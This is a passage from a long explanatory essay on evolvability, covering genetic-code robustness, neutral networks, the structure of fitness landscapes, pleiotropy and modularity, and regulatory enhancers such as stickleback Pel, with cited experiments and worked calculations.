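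The simulations recorded where populations ended up, not how long they took, so they don't measure how much the code speeds up evolution. The differences between codes were small. In GB1, a randomly chosen direct path to the highest peak went uphill all the way 5.5% of the time under the least robust codes and 5.8% under the most robust, after the researchers matched the codes for the size of that peak. Adaptation also took slightly more steps under robust codes, because populations were less likely to get stuck early.

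### Codes that give mutations a wider reach

Pines, Winkler and colleagues (2017), in *Refactoring the Genetic Code for Increased Evolvability*, tried to design a code to speed up evolution in the laboratory. Under the natural code, single-letter changes to a codon lead to an average of 6.1 different outcomes out of a possible nine, counting a stop signal as one outcome. Reassigning nine codons raised the average by about 10%, and reassigning 30 raised it by about 25%. Their most thorough redesign reassigned 60 codons and almost eliminated changes between chemically similar amino acids.

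The extra reach could matter because some of the best mutations need two changed letters in the same codon. When experimenters tried every amino acid at every position in the enzyme DHFR, the four variants that best resisted an antibiotic all needed two changed letters. An *E. coli* cell miscopies a given letter about once in 10¹⁰ generations, so two particular letters would change together only about once in 10²⁰ generations. A population can also acquire the changes one at a time, but only if the intermediate form survives. Of 2,679 amino-acid changes that arose in random-mutation studies of resistance, at most 3.5% needed more than one changed letter.

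Pines and colleagues counted how many amino acids a mutation can reach, but did not test whether populations adapt faster under their codes. Simulations by Rozhoňová and colleagues suggest that this count alone is a poor guide to adaptation, since robust codes put fewer amino acids within reach and still did better on some landscapes. Researchers in a laboratory can discard millions of damaged mutants to find one good one, but in the wild the damage reduces the population's own survival and reproduction. A code with the widest reach might therefore be worse for a free-living organism, even though the natural code is not the most evolvable one possible.

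### Explanations of the code's structure

Selection against errors could explain the code without invoking evolvability. According to Seo and colleagues, *E. coli* misreads about three codons in every 10,000. At that rate, roughly 9% of copies of a 300-amino-acid protein would contain a mistake. A code that made these mistakes less harmful would help a cell immediately, so it could spread by first-order selection. Its effect on later evolution would be a by-product. This explanation fits Freeland and Hurst's finding that the natural code scored better when they weighted errors by how often cells misread them.

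Chemical attraction may have influenced which codons were first assigned to which amino acids. If some amino acids stuck to particular RNA triplets, those triplets could have become their codons, and similar amino acids would have stuck to similar triplets. Seo and colleagues doubt that chemical attraction determined the final code, because the measured attractions are weak and unspecific, and transfer RNAs can still work after experimenters alter the part that recognises the codon.

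The code may also have grown as cells evolved ways to make new amino acids. An early code probably had fewer amino acids, and a new one could have taken over some codons from the amino acid it was made from. This would explain why amino acids from the same production pathway tend to have codons with the same first letter. Freeland and Hurst point out that if this history explained the code's robustness, protection should be greatest against changes at the second and third letters, which leave the shared first letter alone. But the natural code does very well for changes at the first letter and is unremarkable at the second, where 22% of shuffled codes do better.

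The code's robustness might have arisen without selection for it. Suppose a cell accidentally duplicated the gene for a transfer RNA and the gene for the enzyme that loads it with an amino acid. The copies could then mutate to match a neighbouring codon with a slightly different amino acid. After many such duplications, similar amino acids would have similar codons simply because the molecules that match them had a common origin.

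Gene exchange among early cells, an idea associated with the biologist Carl Woese, mainly explains why nearly all life has the same code. A cell can use a neighbour's gene only if both read it the same way. If early cells often swapped genes, those with a widespread code would have had access to more useful ones, and rarer codes would have died out. Today the shared code also lets viruses use the cells they infect, as *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism* (2025) notes.

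More than one of these explanations could be right, and none of them requires selection for evolvability.

### Why the code stopped changing

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, called the code a "frozen accident". His claim that the code became fixed is easier to defend than his claim that it arose by chance. Once cells relied on thousands of proteins, giving a codon a new meaning would have changed many of them at once, unlike a mutation in a single gene, and some of those changes would have been lethal.

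The exceptions fit this account, since most natural variants of the code give a new meaning to a stop codon, which alters few existing proteins. Codons switch from one amino acid to another less often. In some *Candida* yeasts, CUG now means serine instead of leucine, apparently after a long period in which cells read it both ways. Seo and colleagues found that the six variant codes they examined were all less robust than the standard one, so selection for robustness does not explain these changes.

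Any contribution the code makes to evolvability therefore arose once, before bacteria, plants and animals diverged. It has affected nearly every protein since, but the code did not keep improving as life became more complex.

Biologists can now change the code deliberately. Robertson, Rehm and colleagues reported in *Escherichia coli with a 57-codon genetic code* (2025) that they had built a bacterium, Syn57, without seven of the usual codons. In designing its four-million-letter genome, they replaced about 100,000 codons with others of the same meaning, so the proteins stayed the same. Syn57 grows more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*, according to ZME Science's *Scientists create synthetic organism that rewrites life's universal genetic code*. The review *Advances in large DNA fragment assembly for microbial cell factory engineering* (2026) lists several other recoded strains, including one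 with a single stop codon.

Similar work has begun outside bacteria. In *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues (2026) removed 13 codons from several important genes in an alga's chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that carry out photosynthesis. The algae survived and could still photosynthesise.

Life evidently does not need all 64 codons. But the engineers who removed some of them planned ahead, which natural selection cannot do. They replaced those codons with synonyms throughout a gene or genome before taking away any codon's meaning.

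## Robust genotype–phenotype maps: how tolerance of mutations can help find new forms

Many mutations change a molecule's sequence without stopping it from working. Mutational robustness is the tendency of a trait to stay the same when the sequence behind it mutates. The genetic code is one source of this robustness. Folding is another, because many different RNA or protein sequences fold into the same shape.

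In several experiments, robust molecules evolved new abilities faster than fragile ones. This is surprising because robustness gives selection fewer new variants to work with. If 90 of every 100 mutations leave a trait unchanged, only ten produce new variants, while a fragile trait might supply 100. *Robustness and evolvability* (Wagner, 2008) uses RNA to explain how robustness can still speed up adaptation.

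### Many sequences, few shapes

An RNA strand folds back on itself when its letters pair up: G with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. Here, "shape" simply means which letters pair with which. Many RNA molecules need the right shape to work, and computers can predict the shape from the sequence.

In the short strand GGGAAACCC, for example, the three Gs can pair with the three Cs, leaving the As as a loop. A mutation in the loop usually doesn't affect the shape. Even the paired letters can change if they do so in the right order. A C opposite a G can mutate to U, because G and U still pair. The G can then mutate to A, because A pairs with U. These two mutations turn a G–C pair into an A–U pair, and the strand keeps its shape throughout.

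Sequences like these form a neutral network, a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift through the network without losing the function that depends on the shape.

These networks can be enormous. A strand of n letters has 4ⁿ possible sequences but only about 1.8ⁿ possible shapes. For 30 letters, that is about 10¹⁸ sequences and 45 million shapes, so each shape has an average of 25 billion sequences. Some shapes have far more sequences than others. In a sample of a million random sequences, Wagner found the most common shape about 1,700 times and many others only once. Even a shape that turns up once in a million sequences has about 10¹² sequences in total.

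Each 30-letter sequence has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. Wagner counted how many of these neighbours kept the same shape and how many different new shapes the others had. Sequences with more neighbours of the same shape had fewer new shapes among the rest (a correlation of −0.64), so for a single sequence, robustness reduces variation.

For a whole shape, the relationship was the reverse (a correlation of 0.55). Robust shapes tend to have much larger networks, and different parts of a network border on different shapes. Wagner took 100 sequences from the same network and listed the new shapes next to each one. Typically, 60% of the entries on the combined list were distinct. The figure would have been 1% if all 100 sequences bordered on the same new shapes.

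Real populations are far too small to fill a network, so Wagner also simulated populations that each began as 500 identical sequences. Every sequence mutated once per generation, and copies of the survivors replaced any that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust shape were one mutation away from an average of 2,118 new shapes, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, fragile shape. The robust populations lost fewer members to harmful mutations in each generation, so their sequences became more diverse.

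Having more new shapes within reach doesn't necessarily help a population find one particular shape. In another test, Wagner started from a random shape and kept mutating the sequence until it folded into a second random shape. The robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference. The searches typically passed through 63 shapes, so the starting point soon stopped mattering. They tended to be somewhat shorter when the target was a common shape.

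### When robustness speeds adaptation

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when robustness helps a population adapt. In their model, a share q of mutations is neutral. Every other mutation produces one of K phenotypes accessible from the current genotype, out of P alternatives in total. A neutral mutation does not change the phenotype, but it changes which K phenotypes the next mutation can produce. The environment then changes, and one of the P alternatives becomes the fittest.

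If K equals P, every phenotype is accessible from every genotype. Neutral mutations then achieve nothing, and robustness always slows adaptation.

Suppose instead that P is 100 and K is 5, and that the new best phenotype is not among the five accessible from the current genotype. The quickest route is a neutral mutation followed by one that changes the phenotype. The neutral mutation happens with probability q and has a 5/100 chance of bringing the target within reach. The next mutation changes the phenotype with probability 1 − q and has a 1/5 chance of producing the target. Multiplying these gives:

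q × 5/100 × (1 − q) × 1/5 = q(1 − q)/100

| Share of mutations that are neutral | Chance that one mutation succeeds if K = 100 | Chance that two mutations succeed if K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 111 | 1 in 1,111 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,111 |

With K = 5, a population is most likely to reach the target at an intermediate level of robustness. If robustness is too low, the population rarely reaches a genotype from which the target is accessible, and if it is too high, the population rarely mutates from there to the target. In the full model, which also follows how neutral variants spread or disappear by chance, adaptation is again fastest at an intermediate level, and that level rises as K becomes smaller relative to P.

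RNA meets the condition easily. Draghi and colleagues estimated that about 19 shapes, out of more than 60,000, are accessible from a typical 40-letter strand. A neutral mutation replaces about 30% of the accessible shapes. In their simulations of RNA evolution, adaptation was again fastest at an intermediate level of robustness.

Robustness is less useful for adaptation in large populations and at high mutation rates. A plausible reason is that such populations already contain some individuals one mutation away from the target, even if most mutations are harmful. The benefit of robustness may therefore be smallest in the very large microbial populations that are easiest to study.

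Genotypes with the same favoured phenotype can also face a trade-off between producing it reliably and adapting when the environment changes. Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama (2026), in *Global geometry of the genotype—phenotype map illuminates a trade-off*, built a model small enough for them to examine all 32,768 genotypes. Genotypes that reliably produced the favoured phenotype tended to be surrounded by others that also did. Less reliable genotypes were nearer the edge of this region and closer to genotypes suited to other environments. In simulations, frequent environmental change favoured the less reliable genotypes. This agrees with Wagner's result for single sequences and suggests that selection won't always favour the most robust part of a network.

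### Laboratory tests

In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011) tested whether hidden variation helps a population adapt. They used a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, in this case cutting other RNA. In each of ten generations, they introduced about one mutation per molecule into two populations and kept the molecules that still worked. The populations became diverse, but their average activity didn't change.

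The researchers then gave the ribozymes a chemically altered target to cut. Compared with a population that started without hidden variation, activity had risen about eight times as fast in one diverse population and six times as fast in the other by the fifth generation. One successful variant had four mutations, none of which had significantly improved the ribozyme's original activity, but about a tenth of the molecules in the diverse populations already had at least one of them.

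These figures leave out the ten generations spent accumulating the variation. That head start is realistic, because a population in nature would often have accumulated variation before the environment changed, but it means the figures don't measure how much robustness speeds up evolution overall. All the populations also descended from the same robust ribozyme, so the experiment didn't compare robust molecules with fragile ones.

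Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues (2006), in *Protein stability promotes evolvability*, made that comparison with two versions of a P450 enzyme. The versions differed in eight of 464 amino acids and were about equally active, but one withstood temperatures 15°C higher. Extra stability makes a protein more robust because most mutations weaken its fold, and a more stable protein can lose some stability and stay folded.

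The researchers gave both versions an average of 4.5 DNA mutations per gene. About 61% of the stable version's mutants still folded well, compared with 33% of the less stable version's. They looked for mutants with new or improved activity on five chemicals, using 8,160 tests for each version, and found 13 from the stable version and four from the other. A mutation let one of the 13 act on the painkiller naproxen but also reduced its heat tolerance by 8°C. The same mutation stopped the less stable version from folding properly.

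The threefold difference is imprecise because it is based on only 17 successes. Bloom and colleagues could not tell whether stability helped useful mutations more than other mutations, or simply let more mutants of every kind survive.

The experiment with yellow fluorescent protein described earlier (Zheng, Guo and Wagner, 2020, *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*) gives another reason to distinguish robustness from hidden variation. When selection for green began, the weakly selected populations had more genetic diversity, and one of the two mutations that turn the protein green was more common in them. Yet they did not adapt fastest, which suggests that hidden variation was not all that mattered.

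The strongly selected populations did instead, because a mutation that turned the protein green usually came with others. The protein was 412 times as likely to acquire some other mutation as one of the two that change its colour, and many of the others did damage. Robust proteins could tolerate the damage and still glow. When the researchers added random mutations to every population, the strongly selected ones contained 3.8 times as many cells greener than the original as the weakly selected ones did, and 326 times as many as populations that had evolved without selection.

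Wagner said in a University of Zurich statement about the experiment that there was "no need for this controversy" over whether evolvability can evolve, because selection for brightness and selection for evolvability had worked together. That is a lot to conclude from one protein. The researchers introduced about 0.84 amino-acid changes per protein per generation, more than ten million times the natural rate in *E. coli*. At lower rates, the folding mutations would still be useful because they make the protein brighter, but Zheng and colleagues leave open whether strong selection would give the greatest evolvability.

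Selection for a new function can also reduce robustness. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012) found this with an RNA enzyme in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*. In *Low protein expression enhances phenotypic evolvability by intensifying selection on folding stability*, Karve, Dasmeh and colleagues (2022) evolved a green fluorescent protein towards cyan and found that it adapted better when cells made less of it. Cells that make a lot of a protein can tolerate more variants that fold badly, so selection for stability is weaker.

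### Paths to higher fitness

Neutral networks make local peaks rarer because a population can drift among equally fit genotypes until it reaches one from which a mutation can increase fitness. Navigability is how easily an evolving population can reach high fitness, though biologists measure it in several ways.

Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, studied computer models of RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of proteins into complexes. They gave each phenotype a random fitness, then chose a target phenotype at random and made it the fittest. Almost every other phenotype had a path to the target along which fitness never fell.

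This is surprising because random fitness usually leaves a population stuck, like the bacterium under maximal epistasis that stopped improving after about 17 steps. In that calculation every genotype had its own random fitness, whereas here all genotypes with the same phenotype have the same fitness.

Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of this research, give a formula that shows how much the difference matters. If a connected neutral network borders on E other phenotypes and every phenotype has a random fitness, the network is a peak only if it is the fittest of the E + 1. The chance of that is:

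1 / (E + 1)

If a 30-letter RNA sequence and its 90 neighbours each have a random fitness, the sequence has a 1 in 91 chance of being a peak. In Wagner's simulation, populations with the robust shape were next to about 2,118 other shapes after ten generations. A network with that many neighbouring shapes has at most about a 1 in 2,100 chance of being a peak. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* similarly shows that the sizes of connected neutral networks and the number of phenotypes around them predict how rugged a landscape is.

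Measurements on real molecules also show that a landscape can have many peaks and still be easy to climb. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2023 study of the bacterial enzyme DHFR by Papkou and colleagues. The landscape was highly rugged, but uphill paths led to its high peaks from a large share of all genotypes, and simulated populations often reached high fitness. A later study found that the landscape of TetR, a bacterial protein that controls genes, was also rugged and navigable.

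Large basins don't fully explain these results. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Li and Zhang, which found that higher peaks generally have larger basins but that populations won't necessarily reach them. Because basins overlap, a population that could climb to the highest peak may still take a different path and end up on a lower one. Even if every genotype has a random fitness, the average peak in a landscape of long DNA sequences is accessible from about 53% of all genotypes.

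To allow for this, Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure based on where populations actually end up:

navigational ruggedness = 1 − average fitness of the peaks that populations reach

The highest peak has a fitness of 1. Suppose a landscape has just one other peak, with a fitness of 0.5. If 80% of populations reach the higher peak, the average fitness reached is 0.9 and the navigational ruggedness is 0.1. If only 20% do, the ruggedness is 0.4, although the landscape has the same number of peaks.

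Neutral networks can also hinder adaptation. In a 2024 study of biomorphs, simple figures that a computer grows from numerical genes, 68% of simulated searches stopped on a local peak. The other 32% were still running after a million steps, most likely wandering on large neutral plateaus. For RNA, by contrast, Greenbury and colleagues found that simulated populations were likely to use the available paths between the shapes of functional molecules.

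The number of peaks can be misleading in other models too. In *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, Chaturvedi (2026) passed genotypes through several layers of random rules to produce phenotypes. Some maps with many genes and few layers had few peaks but were still hard to climb. But Chaturvedi counted only paths on which every mutation raised fitness, even though most mutations in the model were neutral. Allowing neutral steps might make these landscapes more navigable.

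### Why simple forms appear so often

Neutral networks differ so much in size that mutation produces some phenotypes far more often than others. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that more than 93% of 30-letter RNA sequences made only of G and C fold into about 10% of the shapes.

The common phenotypes tend to be simple. To see why, suppose that one shape requires particular letters at ten of a sequence's 30 positions, another requires them at 20, and the remaining positions can hold any letter. Then 4²⁰ sequences produce the first shape and 4¹⁰ produce the second, so random sequences produce the first, simpler shape about a million times as often.

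Srivastava and colleagues summarise a more general version of this argument, which Johnston and colleagues made in 2022. A symmetrical or repetitive structure takes less information to describe because the same instruction can produce several parts. A ring of six identical proteins, for instance, needs instructions for one kind of protein instead of six. Random mutations are therefore more likely to produce this ring than one made of six different proteins. This simplicity bias could explain why biological structures are so often symmetrical, even if symmetry brings no advantage.

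Simplicity bias helps evolution find simple solutions faster but makes complicated ones harder to find, even when they are the best. In simulations by Schaper and Louis that the same review describes, populations found common phenotypes orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones. A common phenotype sometimes took over because mutation produced it first, even though a fitter, rarer one was also accessible.

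### Did selection build this robustness?

Much of this structure follows from counting, because when genotypes far outnumber phenotypes, many genotypes must share a phenotype. Srivastava and colleagues point out that unconstrained positions, where any letter will do, could produce most of the features that these maps have in common. RNA's pairing rules come from chemistry, so 30-letter strands would have the same neutral networks even if no organism had ever used RNA.

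Natural RNA molecules look much as one would expect if mutation mostly produced common shapes. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dingle and colleagues in which random sequences accurately predicted the distribution of structural properties in natural RNA. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, also found that natural RNA shapes do not have unusually small neutral networks. Both results can be explained without selection for evolvability.

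Selection can still move a population to a more robust part of a network. Individuals there lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, so their descendants become more common. This benefit is immediate, but it has little effect unless the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is well above one. For a gene of 1,000 letters, the mammalian mutation rate and an effective population of 10,000 give a product of about 0.1. The *E. coli* rate and an effective population of 100 million give about 10. On these rough figures, selection could make a typical bacterial gene more robust but would do little for a mammalian one.

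Robustness to mutation may also be a by-product of robustness to other disturbances. In *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006) discuss the idea that mechanisms for coping with a changing environment also compensate for many mutations. Selection for proteins that still work when cells misread a codon would also protect them against mutations with similar effects.

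Most proteins have little more stability than they need. Bloom and colleagues think this is because extra stability usually brings no immediate benefit, while most mutations reduce it. If selection strongly favoured robustness for the sake of future adaptation, one might expect proteins to have plenty of stability to spare.

Selection has therefore probably made particular molecules somewhat more robust, but it didn't create the neutral networks. These networks make evolution's search easier, but they aren't an improvement that evolution made, because a search using only mutation would have had them from the start.

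## Modular gene regulation and developmental toolkits

Neutral networks follow largely from chemistry, but the genes that control how an embryo develops evolved. Many of these genes show pleiotropy, the influence of one gene or mutation on several traits. *Pitx1*, for example, helps build a fish's jaws, pituitary gland and pelvic fins, so a mutation that improves the fins could ruin the jaws. Pavlicev and Wagner (2012) ask how likely adaptation is if only some traits should change "without affecting those that are already in place".

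Organisms can reduce the problem through modularity, which means being organised into parts with many links within each part and few between them. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, apply the idea to the genotype–phenotype map. In a modular map, a mutation may affect several traits that serve the same function but rarely affects traits that serve different functions.

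### Why pleiotropy slows adaptation

Suppose an animal has 40 traits and only one of them needs to change. Half of the mutations that affect this trait improve it, but a mutation has a 10% chance of seriously damaging each other trait it touches. If every mutation touches all 40 traits, the chance that one improves the first trait and spares the other 39 is:

½ × 0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.8%, or 1 in 122

Now divide the traits into four modules of ten, and let each mutation affect only one module. Only a quarter of mutations reach the right module, but those that do have just nine other traits to spare:

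¼ × ½ × 0.9⁹ ≈ 4.8%, or 1 in 21

Useful mutations are now about six times as common.

This example treats damage as all or nothing. Ronald Fisher's geometric model, from 1930, lets an improvement in one trait outweigh small losses in others. Each trait is a dimension of space, the organism is a point, and the best combination of traits, the optimum, is another point. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction and helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum. With many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to the direction of the optimum, and a step at right angles takes the organism slightly farther away.

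The chance that a mutation helps is roughly the chance that a value drawn from a bell curve lies more than x standard deviations above the average, where:

x = r√n / 2d

Here n is the number of traits, r is the size of the mutation and d is the distance to the optimum. The table uses r = d/5. The speeds reflect that a smaller benefit adds less fitness and makes a mutation more likely to die out while it is rare.

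| Traits that each mutation affects | Mutations that help | Speed of adaptation, relative to 25 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | 1/11 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 1/580 |

In a 2000 paper, the geneticist H. Allen Orr named this slowdown the cost of complexity and found that, for mutations of a given size, adaptation slows at least in proportion to the number of traits. The notes *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) explain the paper.

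Modules help less in Fisher's model than in the simple example. Suppose 100 traits form four modules of 25. If one module contains all the mismatch with the environment, adaptation is about 2.8 times as fast as without modules, even though three-quarters of mutations now affect the other modules, where they can only do harm. If the mismatch is spread evenly over the four modules, modularity makes no difference, because each module has fewer traits but is also closer to its own optimum, so a mutation of the same size overshoots more easily. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, similarly concluded that modules and other changes to the model reduce the cost of complexity only "to a limited extent". The benefit depends on some functions needing to change while others stay the same.

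Real mutations seem to affect far fewer traits than Fisher's model assumes. *The adaptive space of complexity* describes a genome-wide study in which most genes affected only a few traits, and *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* reports that recent research favours modular pleiotropy over the idea that every gene affects every trait. Limited pleiotropy can still reduce fitness. Christodoulaki, Nolte and colleagues (2022), in *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects*, mixed fruit fly populations that had adapted to the same environment through different genes. They inferred that the adaptive changes had measurable harmful side effects on fitness, spread over many genes that each contributed weakly.

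Pleiotropy can also speed adaptation if several traits need to change together. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast* followed up an earlier experiment in which 85% of the first beneficial mutations improved growth both by fermentation and by respiration. Later mutations were more modular. In *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate*, the genes that distantly related plants had repeatedly used to adapt to climate tended to be more pleiotropic, possibly because such genes have larger effects on each trait. A large change with side effects can benefit a population far from its optimum but is more likely to harm one close to it.

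### Goals that share sub-goals

Modules may speed up later adaptation, but that doesn't explain why they evolved. Computer simulations usually produce designs without modules, because these far outnumber modular ones and often need fewer components. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that they could evolve modular designs by repeatedly changing the task.

They evolved circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs, w, x, y and z. One goal was to report whether x differs from y *and* w differs from z. The other goal replaced *and* with *or*, so both required the same two comparisons and differed only in how to combine the answers. Under the first goal alone, evolution typically produced a compact circuit of about ten gates that could not be divided into meaningful parts. When the goal alternated every 20 generations, a typical circuit had 11 gates in three modules, one for each comparison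 and one to combine the answers. Changing the goal then required only a few new connections in the last module.

*Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) measured how many generations random starting populations needed to solve such tasks. Alternating goals could greatly reduce the number, especially for harder tasks. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009), the speed-up for logic circuits grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a constant goal. If one task takes ten times as long as another under a constant goal, its speed-up is therefore about five times as large, so it takes only about twice as long as the other when goals alternate. Extrapolating this to a goal as complicated as an animal would be risky. The experimenters also chose goals with common parts,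 and alternating between random goals rarely helped.

The 2009 model shows in a simple case why alternating between goals can lead to modules. Its output equals a times the first input plus b times the second. Goal 1 is to turn the inputs 1 and 1 into an output of 1, which any values with a + b = 1 achieve. If connections are penalized by a² + b², the best of these solutions is a = b = ½, which uses both inputs. Goal 2 is to turn the inputs 1 and −1 into an output of 1, which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both goals, and this solution is modular because the output depends on just one input.

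A population with a constant goal quickly reaches a solution but moves slowly towards the one with the lowest penalty for connections, because only that small penalty favours further change. Alternating goals push the population strongly towards the one solution they share. If the penalty has 1% of the weight of performance, rapid alternation brings the population to its final design about 100 times faster. This speed-up is in settling on a design, since a population with a constant goal meets that goal long before it finds the solution with the lowest penalty. The circuits in the 2007 simulations, by contrast, still had to find a working solution. Kashtan and colleagues see a link between the two cases in the fitness plateaus on which more complex systems can wander for a long time.

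### Adapting to goals never met before

A population might do well under alternating goals just because it keeps returning to familiar ones. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) therefore tested logic circuits and RNA molecules on new goals. For the RNA, the goals were to fold into a cloverleaf or into versions of it with one arm opened out. The goals changed every 20 generations during runs of 100,000 generations.

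Populations that had evolved under alternating goals often adapted to a familiar goal within one generation, through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. Alternation had produced what Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers, positions in the genome where one mutation switches a whole module between two working forms. In the circuits, alternation also reduced the median effect of mutations outside their own module to a quarter of what it was after evolution under a constant goal.

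The researchers then started new populations with equal numbers of genomes from each history and gave them goals that neither had met. When the new goal combined old sub-goals in a new way, descendants of the genomes from alternating environments took over in about 75% of the circuit runs and 68% of the RNA runs. When one sub-goal was itself new, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but the RNA populations showed no significant difference in adaptation. With random goals, circuits from the two histories were equally likely to take over.

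These populations could therefore generalise, but only to problems structured like those they had already solved. This may be one reason alternating environments gave the fixed-rate populations of Kumawat and colleagues no advantage on new tasks. Once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits reduced the ability to generalise within a few tens of generations.

It is unclear whether natural environments change in this way often enough. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that alternating goals produce modules only at certain rates of change and sometimes fail to do so in other kinds of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes one such failure in a simulation of hosts and parasites, where modularity did not increase under any of the settings tested, even when only half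 of the host's relevant genes were involved in the contest. The University of Vermont simulations mentioned earlier, published as *The variability of evolvability*, compared constant and variable environments in 105 set-ups. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025), environmental changes sometimes helped populations reach higher fitness peaks and sometimes hindered them.

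*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* used bacteria as a natural test of whether species from more variable environments have more modular networks of chemical reactions, and later papers cite it for finding that they do. But when Kazuhiro Takemoto repeated the analysis in 2013 with more complete reaction data, he could not confirm the relationship.

### The cost of connections

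Modules may evolve for a simpler reason, which is that selection favours fewer and shorter connections. An animal has to grow its nerve fibres, supply them with energy and wait for signals to travel along them. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether this selection is enough to produce modules.

They evolved networks that received input from an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The task, which stayed the same throughout, was to report whether there was an object on both sides. In one set of 50 runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured shorter connections, although connection length counted only a quarter of the time.

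After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost had a median modularity score of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those without one. The score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The network handled the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. The networks with a connection cost also performed slightly better, with a median of 100% correct answers compared with 98%.

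Clune and colleagues then took networks that had solved the task perfectly and changed the question to whether there was an object on *either* side. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of three generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved without one. When the question changed from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and about 220. Adaptation was around 20 times faster in each case. The cost still applied after the change, so these figures combine the effects of a modular starting point and continued selection for short connections.

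The old and new tasks also shared their sub-problems, as in the simulations by Kashtan and Alon, so the 20-fold figure is weak evidence about adaptation to unrelated tasks. A connection cost also made networks more modular when the task didn't have separate parts, though the effect was smaller. In that test, the networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016) that a connection cost can also produce modules within modules.

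Fewer or shorter connections help an organism immediately, so this explanation avoids Lynch's general objection to selection for evolvability. Draghi and Wagner (2008) dispute part of that objection, denying that such selection requires competition between groups. The evidence that organisms limit their connections is strongest for nervous systems and blood vessels. For gene regulatory networks, Clune and colleagues can only suggest possible disadvantages of extra connections, such as taking up the limited space near a gene where proteins can bind.

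*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* offers an explanation that fits those gene networks better. Nearly all of an animal's cells have the same genome, but they must behave differently in different organs. If a new pattern of gene activity becomes useful in one organ, selection favours ways of producing it that leave the old patterns intact elsewhere. Modules can then evolve even if the environment stays the same.

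### Separate switches for one gene

Many animal genes have several enhancers, stretches of DNA that are typically a few hundred letters long and often far from the gene. Proteins present in a particular tissue attach to an enhancer and turn the gene on there. A mutation in the gene's coding sequence changes the protein wherever the body makes it, but a mutation in one enhancer may change only where, when or how strongly one organ uses the gene, and so can leave other organs unaffected.

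The best-known example is the loss of the pelvis in threespine sticklebacks. Marine sticklebacks have a pelvis with long spines, which make them hard for larger fish to swallow. When glaciers melted at the end of the last ice age, sticklebacks colonised many new lakes, and in some they lost their pelvic spines. Possible reasons include a shortage of predatory fish, a shortage of calcium for bone, and insects that catch young fish by the spines.

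In 2004, Michael Shapiro, David Kingsley and colleagues crossed marine sticklebacks with lake sticklebacks that had almost no pelvis. They traced most of the difference in pelvis size to a region of the genome that contains the gene *Pitx1*. The Pitx1 protein was identical in both kinds of fish. The lake fish still made it in parts of the head, but not where the pelvis would normally develop.

In 2010, Frank Chan, Kingsley and colleagues identified the missing switch as an enhancer called *Pel*, which lake fish from several populations had lost through different but overlapping deletions. When the researchers joined a marine fish's *Pel* to a working *Pitx1* gene and put both into the eggs of lake fish, some of the resulting fish grew pelvic structures. Disabling the gene itself would have been much worse, since mice without a working *Pitx1* die around birth. Because the pelvis had a separate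 switch, a single mutation could greatly change the fish's anatomy without fatal side effects.

In 2019, Kathleen Xie and colleagues reported that *Pel* also contains long runs of alternating DNA letters that make chromosomes break unusually often, which would help explain why different populations lost it independently. These runs resemble the mutation-prone repeats that evolved in Barnett and colleagues' bacteria, but nobody has shown that selection favoured the runs in *Pel* because they cause deletions.

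Destroying a switch is easier than making one, so the stickleback case can't show how readily regulation produces new traits. Continued production of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, is a modest example of a gain. Most mammals stop making lactase after weaning. In many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals, a single-letter change in a regulatory region of DNA keeps the lactase gene active in adulthood. Different changes with this effect arose in Europe and East Africa.

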